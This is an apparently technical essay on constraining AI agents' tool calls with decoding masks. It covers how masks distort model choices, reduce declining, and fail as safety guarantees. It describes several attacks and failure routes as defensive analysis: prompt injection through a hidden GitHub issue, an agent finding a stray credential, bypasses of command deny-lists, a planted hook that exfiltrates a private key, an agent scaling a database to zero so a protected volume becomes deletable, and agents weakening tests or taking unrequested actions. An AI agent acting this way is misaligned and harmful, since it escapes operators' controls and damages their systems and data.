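ASAp can require many drafts. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp must encounter each error before it can account for it, so it slows down when many errors are possible. The published version of that work, by Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025), accepts some distortion to reduce computation. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) rejects ASAp for its task, arguing that the space of valid programs is too large for a bank of past samples to cover.

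A newer method estimates h with a model trained beforehand. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw 1,000 unmasked outputs from the language model for each grammar and record which are valid. They use these to train a small statistical model, SHIM, that estimates h from the candidate token and the current position in the grammar. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of this estimate to the logit of each allowed token. The mask still applies, so SHIM can't make a barred token available.

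The tests of SHIM used Mistral-7B, an older model, and 14 grammars for short logical formulas. The simpler full version of SHIM was closer to conditioning than the ordinary mask on 12 of the 14, and its average KL divergence was less than a quarter of the mask's. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for the mask and 16.6 for ASAp. SHIM may have been faster than the mask because it avoided some long detours that the mask forced on the model. With its limit of 100 samples per grammar, ASAp was further from conditioning than the ordinary mask on 11 of the 14 grammars, so stopping a correction early can give worse results than not correcting at all.

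The difference in sampling time was larger for database queries. On the full query grammar, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample, while SHIM took three to four seconds. SHIM improved on the mask for three of the four queries tested. Two other sampling methods were also slower than SHIM. The one from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) took 2.4 to 20 times as long per valid sample, and CARS rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts.

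SHIM may suit agents less well than these figures suggest. Its estimate of h depends on the position in the grammar but not on the rest of the input, so it learns an average across inputs. For example, "delete_" may nearly always lead to "volume" after a disk-space alert but to "snapshot" in a session about old backups, and a single estimate can't be right for both. Özgü and colleagues did not test tool calls.

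### Simpler remedies for tool calls

An agent with six tools doesn't need to estimate h for tool names. The software can compute the model's probability for each complete allowed name, rescale these probabilities to sum to one, and sample a name from them. This conditions on the name being allowed and takes a few extra evaluations of very short texts. The arguments need separate treatment if the rule bars some of their values.

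The software can also let the model write the call without a mask, discard the call if the rule bars it, and draw again from the same point. This method, rejection sampling, reproduces conditioning exactly. According to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), the expected computation per output is proportional to 1/G, where G is the probability that an unmasked draft is valid. In the example G is 0.335, so the software needs about three drafts on average. If the model gave barred calls 99.9% of the probability, the software would need about 1,000. It should therefore stop after a few attempts and pass the decision to the operator. The method also needs random sampling, since greedy decoding would repeat the barred call.

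Tool names can also help. If the tools were called `volume_delete` and `snapshot_delete`, the barred and allowed names would differ from the first token. A mask would then give `snapshot_delete` a probability of about 10%, assuming that the new names didn't change the model's preferences. Shared prefixes like those Manus uses work well when a rule bars a whole group of tools, because the mask can act at the first token, but they push the agent towards a barred tool's neighbours when the rule bars only that tool.

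### When every allowed output is a tool call

Correcting the proportions doesn't help if the best choice is missing from the allowed set, as in the earlier example, which allowed only `restart_service` and `scale_service`. If the model assigns 90% probability to `ask_operator`, 6% to `restart_service` and 4% to `scale_service` after an apparent false alarm, both masking and conditioning raise the last two to 60% and 40%.

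A mask can also make an agent less likely to decline when declining is still possible. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this with 200 user requests from MetaTool, a benchmark for choosing tools. Each request appeared in two versions. One offered ten tools that included a suitable one, and the other offered ten unsuitable tools, so that the right answer was "None". Three small models, Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, answered in English and Korean under three conditions:

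- In the free condition, the model could write up to 256 tokens with no mask.
- In the short condition, there was still no mask, but the software stopped the model at the end of its first line.
- In the constrained condition, the one-line limit remained, and a mask allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

The prompt was identical in all three conditions. The difference between the short and free conditions therefore measures the effect of length, and the difference between the constrained and short conditions measures the effect of the mask. Comparing only the free and constrained conditions would have combined the two effects. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points. The first three columns of figures cover requests where the model should have declined.

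| Model and language | Declining: length | Declining: mask | Declining: both | Choosing the right tool: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

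Together, the line limit and the mask made models clearly worse at declining in four of the six cases and clearly better in none. Measuring them separately matters because their effects can cancel out. In Korean, the line limit lowered the smallest model's score by 20 points and the mask raised it by 19.5, so someone measuring only the combined effect would have concluded that constraints had no effect.

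In the right-hand column, most of the 4B model's large gain came from the line limit, which alone added 54 points in English and 49 in Korean. The scorer rejected any answer that named two tools, so long explanations that compared tools probably counted as wrong. The mask added another 6 points in English and 14 in Korean.

Compared with the short condition, the mask turned 698 wrong answers into a correct "None". In 545 of these cases, the unmasked output had contained no readable answer. The scorer had not rejected a correct decision because of its form in any of the 698 cases. Lee concludes that the mask repairs the format of answers without improving the models' judgement. The mask also makes models more likely to name a tool than they are under free generation.

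Part of that shift could occur because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways and the mask permits only one. Suppose a model calls a tool 40% of the time and declines 60% of the time, with 20% of all its responses beginning with "None" and 40% beginning with other refusals such as "There is no suitable tool". A mask that allows only "None" and the tool names removes those other refusals but keeps the tool calls, because the model already uses the one permitted spelling of each tool's name. The chance of declining then falls from 60% to 33%, since "None" accounts for 20 of the remaining 60 percentage points.

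These results may not carry over to larger models. Lee gave the models plain text to continue instead of using the chat format their makers document. In a side test with the chat format, the two larger models declined more accurately and all three produced far fewer unreadable answers. All the results come from one type of server software.

### Keeping a way out

Applying the grammar only inside a call, as advised earlier, leaves the model free to decline in ordinary text. But once the model has opened a call, it has to finish one. If the mask then blocks the call it intended to make, it can avoid harm only by calling a harmless tool, so the grammar should always include at least one.

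Calling `ask_operator` makes sense when something needs to happen but the rule bars the obvious action, as when the disk really is filling up and every volume is in use. Waiting is better if the alert is false or nobody is on duty to answer. The operations agent has no tool for waiting, but the operator could add one called `no_action`, with a free-text argument for the model to explain its reason. The explanation would also give the operator a record of what the agent would otherwise have tried.

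Leaving these options open doesn't ensure that the agent uses them. If the model gives `ask_operator` a probability of 1%, a mask may raise it only slightly. The software can instead measure how much probability the rule removes and send the operator a question when the share is high. An exploratory analysis by Lee offers some support for a threshold. The harm to declining had little relation to the share of first-token probability that the mask would remove until that share reached about 48%, then rose steeply. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 32% to 52%, and comes from the same small models.

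When tool names share a beginning, the software should measure how much the mask removes by adding up the probabilities of all complete barred names, rather than by checking the first token. In the snapshot example, the mask removes nothing at the first step, although the rule bars 66.5% of the calls the model would make. The threshold should also be high enough that the operator doesn't receive a question at every turn.

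### Effects on the quality of the work

Studies seem to disagree about whether output constraints help. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the constraints do and how often models make format errors without them. As Lee reports, *The Format Tax* (2026) found that instructing models to use a format lowered performance by 3.9 points on average, while enforcing that format during decoding lowered it by only another 1.6. Its conclusions exclude tool calls, because a list of permitted tools determines which answers the model can give, as well as how it writes them.

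Lee also describes three studies from 2026 in which a valid format hid a failure. Ray found that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters produced fully valid output under a strict schema but gave fewer correct answers. Zhou made an 8-billion-parameter model criticise its own reasoning in a fixed format, and it followed the format almost perfectly but didn't correct itself any better. When Li, Zhang and Lv applied a schema to whole replies, every open model they tested went from always calling tools to never calling them, because the schema barred the character that opens a call. In the earlier false-alarm example, the operator had similarly left out the option to decline.

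The table compares these findings with some from earlier sections.

| Task | Models | Effect of the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Using unfamiliar tools (ToolDec) | 7 billion parameters | Accuracy rose from 0% to 52% |
| Writing whole web requests (Maninger and colleagues) | Several open models | Correct requests rose by 209% on average |
| Choosing among ten tools (Lee, mask only) | 0.6 to 4 billion | Accuracy rose by 6 to 33 points |
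| Declining when no tool fits (Lee, mask only) | 0.6 to 4 billion | From a fall of 24 points to a rise of 20 |
| Answering under a strict schema (Ray) | Under 3 billion | All output valid, fewer correct answers |
| Criticising its own reasoning (Zhou) | 8 billion | Near-perfect format, no better correction |

Constraints helped most where models failed by writing nonexistent names or arguments, and helped least, or did harm, where the task depended on reasoning or on recognising that no listed answer was right. Consistent with this, *Constrained Decoding* found that a model did better when it reasoned first and the constraint covered only its answer.

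Larger models make fewer format errors, so they have less to gain from masking. In Lee's English tests, the mask improved tool choice by 26.5 points for the smallest model, 11.0 for the middle one and 5.9 for the largest. The mask's harm to declining also fell, from about 24 points in the two smaller models to 8.8 in the largest. MENTOR's results on the MANTRA benchmark are consistent with this pattern. Evidence from leading models is scarcer, since Agent-C's small gains with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came from checking finished calls rather than from masking during decoding.

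An operator can't predict from these studies how a mask will affect a particular agent, but can test the mask on a copy of the system. The test should run the same tasks with and without the mask, under the same length limit, and include cases where the right response is to do nothing. The operator should score those cases separately, because a mask can raise an agent's average score by improving its choice of tools while also making it more likely to act when it shouldn't.

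## What a correct mask still cannot guarantee

The strongest claim for masking comes from .txt, a company that builds software for constraining what models write. In *The control layer for AI*, Louf writes that masking tokens makes "the model's possibility space identical to its authorization space". Louf argues that a masked model "cannot" take a forbidden action because it has no way to express it, whereas checks on finished outputs give only a probabilistic "will not".

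One of Louf's examples is a limit on refunds. Instead of asking a model not to approve refunds over $500, the operator compiles the limit into the decoder, which leaves only amounts from 0 to 500 available. For the text of a single call, an exact mask does achieve this match. But the operator cares about what happens to the company's money, and for that the claim needs five premises:

1. Every action the agent can cause passes through the masked output.
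2. Every forbidden effect corresponds to text that software can recognise.
3. The rules match what the operator intends.
4. The facts behind the mask still hold when the live system carries out the action.
5. Permitted actions don't add up to a forbidden effect.

A mask can fail because its rules are wrong or its facts are outdated, as in the earlier examples with vol-17 and vol-23. Even if the operations agent's rules are right and its list of free volumes is always current, the other three premises can still be false.

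### Routes around the mask

The requirement that every action pass through the check long predates language models. Saltzer and Schroeder called it complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and must reliably identify who sent each request.

A mask covers only the calls that one model writes through one decoder. Other programs and people may still affect vol-17. For example, a nightly clean-up program may use the agent's credential, a second agent may run without a mask, or an engineer may act on something the agent wrote.

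Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, make a similar criticism of defences that check an agent's declared tools. These defences assume that the agent has been set up so that every action passes through the check (complete mediation), but they can't ensure it. For example, a script that the agent writes and runs escapes the check. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) presents a gateway that compares an agent's claims about an action with the server's records, and states that it gives no guarantee for effects that bypass the gateway.

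Louf describes an attack in which an agent reads a public GitHub issue containing hidden instructions to fetch files from a private repository. The attack fails because the agent has no tool for private repositories and no valid reference to one, but this holds only if masked calls are the only way to reach the repository. If the agent also has a command line, and the machine holds a credential for the private repository, removing the tool makes little difference. The PocketOS agent found its credential in much this way. Louf accepts that sandboxes, which restrict where an agent can act, remain necessary.

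Hempel and colleagues' system, Kairos, runs the whole agent inside a small virtual machine and checks its operations with a monitor at the machine's boundary. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all reach the monitor as the same kinds of file and network operations. The monitor adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request. Kairos's guarantee holds only if the agent has no unmonitored channel to the outside, and it doesn't cover programs on other machines that hold the same credential.

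The storage platform's own permissions remain necessary however good the mask is, because only the platform receives every deletion request, whoever sends it. The operator should also give the agent a separate credential with only the rights it needs, because the platform can't distinguish between senders who share a credential.

Harm caused through free text is the hardest to prevent. Suppose the agent misreads the situation and tells an engineer that vol-17 is left over from an old project and can be deleted. The engineer has administrator rights and deletes it. The mask worked correctly, because no rule covered the message. Hempel and colleagues likewise exclude harm caused by an agent's reply text alone from the scope of Kairos.

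Masking the name vol-17 in messages would also block genuine questions about it. A better remedy is to have the software that delivers the message add the platform's current record of each volume the agent mentions. The engineer would then see "attached to: order database" below the agent's claim. The platform can also apply its commit check to engineers as well as agents.

Output constraints can themselves be misused to obtain harmful text from a model, so operators should restrict who can set them.

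### Different calls with the same effect

Suppose the operator wants the order database to stay available and bars any command called "stop". The agent can still stop the database by using `scale_service` to set its number of copies to zero. If the operator bars zero too, the agent can still keep customers from placing orders by restarting the database so often that it never finishes starting, shutting down a login service that the database depends on, or running so many copies of another program that the servers have no memory left.

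Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes the same difficulty with a rule against sending messages. The rule works only if its definition of sending includes every way a program can send a message, and some of these may be hard to find. *Metis* (2026), which presents software for checking agents' actions, concludes that a gate has to report which routes to an effect it covers, because tools with different checks can produce the same effect.

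An engineer could compile such a report for the operations agent by working out what each argument of its six tools can do to each service. The report might miss an unusual dependency between services, but the tools and arguments are few enough to examine.

A general shell tool, which runs any command the model writes, removes that limit. No software can determine from the text alone what every possible script will do. If a checker could always tell whether a script would delete vol-17, it could also tell whether any program P that leaves volumes alone finishes. We could give it a script that runs P and then deletes vol-17, and that script would delete the volume only if P finishes. Determining whether P finishes is the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case.

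A mask can still be safe despite the proof if it bars every script that software can't verify. But such a mask also bars some harmless scripts that the operator would authorise.

The text of even a very short command may not show what the command will do. The command `sh cleanup.sh` runs whatever instructions the file contains at the time, and someone can change the file without changing the command.

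Lists of forbidden commands are a weak basis for a mask. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, including one on ShellSieve, a testing system that used a language model to propose ways around 1,709 real command deny-lists from GitHub, then tried them in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the type of workaround. A mask compiled from one of these lists would have the same gaps.

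*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a check that examines a script's system calls while the script runs. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. The check can block one harmful operation and let the rest of the script continue. A prepared profile settles some requests, and a language model judges the others by the task and the tool call that led to them. The check has information that the script's text lacked, but some of its decisions again depend on a model's judgement.

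### A grammar for shell commands

NVIDIA's *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding* tested masking for a shell tool. NVIDIA's software generated grammars from the commands' help text or from tool schemas, and the llguidance engine applied them as masks.

In one experiment, 13 small models attempted the same 299 tasks. Each model wrote a command while a grammar restricted its output, and a parser checked the command for syntax errors before anything ran. If the parser found an error, the model received the error message and tried again without the grammar. With this procedure, the average pass rate rose from 62.5% to 75.2%. The weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved from 16.7% to 59.2%, while Qwen2.5-3B gained only one percentage point.

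| Type of task | Number of tasks | No grammar | Grammar and retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic input and output | 57 | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| Filtering and transforming text | 65 | 55.1% | 72.5% |
| Finding information and acting on it | 139 | 56.9% | 72.2% |
| Loops, chains and similar constructs | 38 | 69.4% | 69.0% |

The published comparison doesn't separate the mask's effect from the effects of the parser and the second attempt, so part of the gain may come from the second attempt. The procedure corrected 676 failures but also turned 181 successes into failures. It gave no benefit on the commands most like full programs, where NVIDIA found the grammars either too restrictive or too permissive to help.

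A higher pass rate means that more commands completed their tasks, but those commands may still be unsafe. In one task, a 360-million-parameter model had to delete every file named in a list. It had written `cat /workspace/files.txt |`, which passes the contents of the list to another command, and its highest-scoring next token would have ended the line. The grammar barred that token, which raised the probability of the token that begins `xargs` from about 23% to more than 99%, based on the five highest scores. The model could then go on to write `xargs rm`, which deletes the files.

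The grammar had therefore helped the model complete a deletion command, although it contained no information about which files the command would delete. If somebody added the order database's files to the list, the command would still be valid and would delete them too. NVIDIA says the grammar isn't meant to prove that accepted commands are safe.

Operators can add restrictions, such as requiring a time limit on network commands or allowing only encrypted web addresses. These rule out some dangerous forms of command, but a request to delete the wrong volume can still go to an encrypted address. Typed function calls have a milder version of this problem. In Dang and Ermon's test, Dream-7B was wrong more than a quarter of the time, even though its calls met the format.

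### Permitted steps that add up

Louf's refund limit allows any amount up to $500. An agent that refunds $400 three times for the same order stays within the limit each time but pays out $1,200. The mask can prevent this if it subtracts earlier refunds from the amount available, and Louf says that the permitted text should depend on earlier steps. But somebody still has to realise that the limit should apply to the total refunded for an order.

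The rule about volumes in use has a less obvious gap. Suppose the platform automatically detaches a volume when its service has no running copies, and no rule protects the order database from being scaled down. The agent could respond to a disk-space alert like this:

1. It scales the order database to zero copies, and the platform detaches vol-17.
2. It calls `list_services`, which correctly reports vol-17 as free.
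3. The software updates the mask, which now permits the deletion of vol-17.
4. The agent deletes vol-17.

A gate would allow the deletion, and so would a commit check on the volume's attachments, because vol-17 is detached by then. The operator wanted to protect data the company needs, and used attachment as a sign that a volume held such data. The agent removed that sign by detaching vol-17, but the company still needs the data on it.

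A rule about the trace could close this gap. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. An automaton for this rule has two states. Reading a file moves it from the first to the second, which has no arrow for sending. Scaling a service to zero could likewise move its volumes into a state with no arrow for deletion. If a different agent did the scaling, this agent's trace wouldn't include it, so the platform would have to store the volumes' state.

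Such rules cover only the combinations someone has anticipated. *Cordon* (2026) reports that none of the safeguards it surveyed treats a task's steps as one unit that software can commit or undo.

Kairos offers a partial solution by delaying some decisions. In one example, a coding agent reads instructions in an online guide to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Legitimate projects use hooks too, so refusing the installation could block normal work. Kairos holds the change in a copy visible only to the agent and lets the agent continue. When the hook later runs and tries to send a private key to an attacker, the monitor blocks the request and discards the hook.

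On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence. A stricter version that refused everything its written policy couldn't approve was about as secure but completed only 42.7%. The advantage came from waiting for more evidence, which a mask can't do because it acts before the call exists. Kairos can't always wait either, because if the agent needs the real answer to a network request, the monitor has to decide before sending it.

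### Why barring "done" doesn't complete the task

Some rules require the agent to do something, such as restart the reporting service after scaling it to zero. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule, and proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which state that something bad never happens.

Let Γ be the set of runs that obey a rule, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of a run σ. The rule is a safety property if

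$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

In words, every run that breaks the rule reaches a point after which no continuation τ can repair it. Deleting a volume that is in use is such a point. A rule that the agent must eventually restart the reporting service has no such point, because the agent could always restart it later.

The proof relies on the monitor observing only the steps so far. Because the program may end at any time, the monitor can't permit a violation that a later step might repair. It also has to reject any bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider illustrates the limit with a seller who has accepted a payment. A monitor can bar every action except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

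A mask redirects the model instead of stopping it. Schneider argues that replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one makes no material difference to the result. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later showed, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), that a more powerful monitor, which can insert its own actions and hold back the program's, can enforce every safety property and some rules that require something to happen eventually.

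If a run ended with the reporting service at zero copies, the operations agent's runtime could scale it up again with ordinary code. The runtime could also use a mask to push the model to make the scaling call, by barring every other output. But neither method ensures that the service starts, since the platform may lack the memory to run it.

Blocking the signal that ends a run gives an even weaker guarantee. Anand and colleagues use it to enforce the requirement to book travel, because their ordering rules alone would let an agent check the distance and then stop. But an agent that can't end its run may still repeat harmless calls until its token budget runs out, and masking can't make a booking succeed if the flight is full.

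A deadline doesn't fully solve the problem. "The reporting service must not be down for more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, because the violation occurs at a definite moment. But a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the agent, since time keeps passing after the agent stops. Schneider uses a similar time limit to show that this kind of monitor can't enforce every safety property.

### A narrower deletion tool

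Operators can avoid some of these problems by giving the agent better tools. Louf proposes tools with typed inputs and outputs, so that a later tool accepts only certain results from earlier ones. In a coding example, `fetch_file` accepts only a file reference that came from a search, and `commit` requires a passing test result for the modified file. Saltzer and Schroeder described a related idea, the protected subsystem, in which other programs can reach some data only through designated procedures.

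The operations agent's `delete_volume` tool takes any volume's name and deletes it immediately. The operator could replace it with two narrower tools:

```
find_unused_volumes() → UnusedVolume[]
retire_volume(volume: UnusedVolume) → ScheduledDeletion
```

The first tool lists volumes that have not been attached to any service for 30 days and gives each one a random code that expires when the run ends. The second tool accepts only these codes. It checks the platform's attachment records again as it writes the change, then schedules the deletion for 48 hours later. A small program behind the tools has permission to delete volumes, but the agent's own credential does not grant it.

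| Premise | With `delete_volume` | With the new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Every action passes through the check | Another program can use the agent's credential to delete volumes | The agent's credential can't delete volumes |
| Forbidden effects have recognisable text | The software must interpret any name the model writes | The software compares the text with a short list of codes |
| Permitted actions don't add up to a forbidden effect | The agent can scale the order database to zero, then delete vol-17 | vol-17 still fails the 30-day test after the database stops |

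The redesign brings all three premises closer to true, but some gaps remain. An administrator can still delete vol-17 directly, perhaps after a misleading message from the agent. The agent can still stop the order database unless the operator puts similar limits on `scale_service`.

Most of the added protection comes from the program behind the tools, which would reject an invented code even with the mask off, so the mask mainly prevents failed attempts. Types also show only where a value came from. In Louf's coding example, a passing test result doesn't prove that the code is correct, because the agent may have weakened the tests first.

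Narrow tools also limit the agent to problems that somebody foresaw. If log files fill the disk, retiring unused volumes may not help, and the agent has to ask the operator. Some operators will keep a shell tool for such cases. They can reduce the risk by running it in a disposable environment without credentials for the live platform.

Even the new tools can't determine whether the user wanted a particular volume deleted. If the user asks the agent to retire vol-23 and it also retires vol-170, the mask permits both calls. Rashidi describes a study of such unrequested actions, with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of cases when the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when it didn't. An operator who uses a mask should therefore still state the limits of the task in the prompt.
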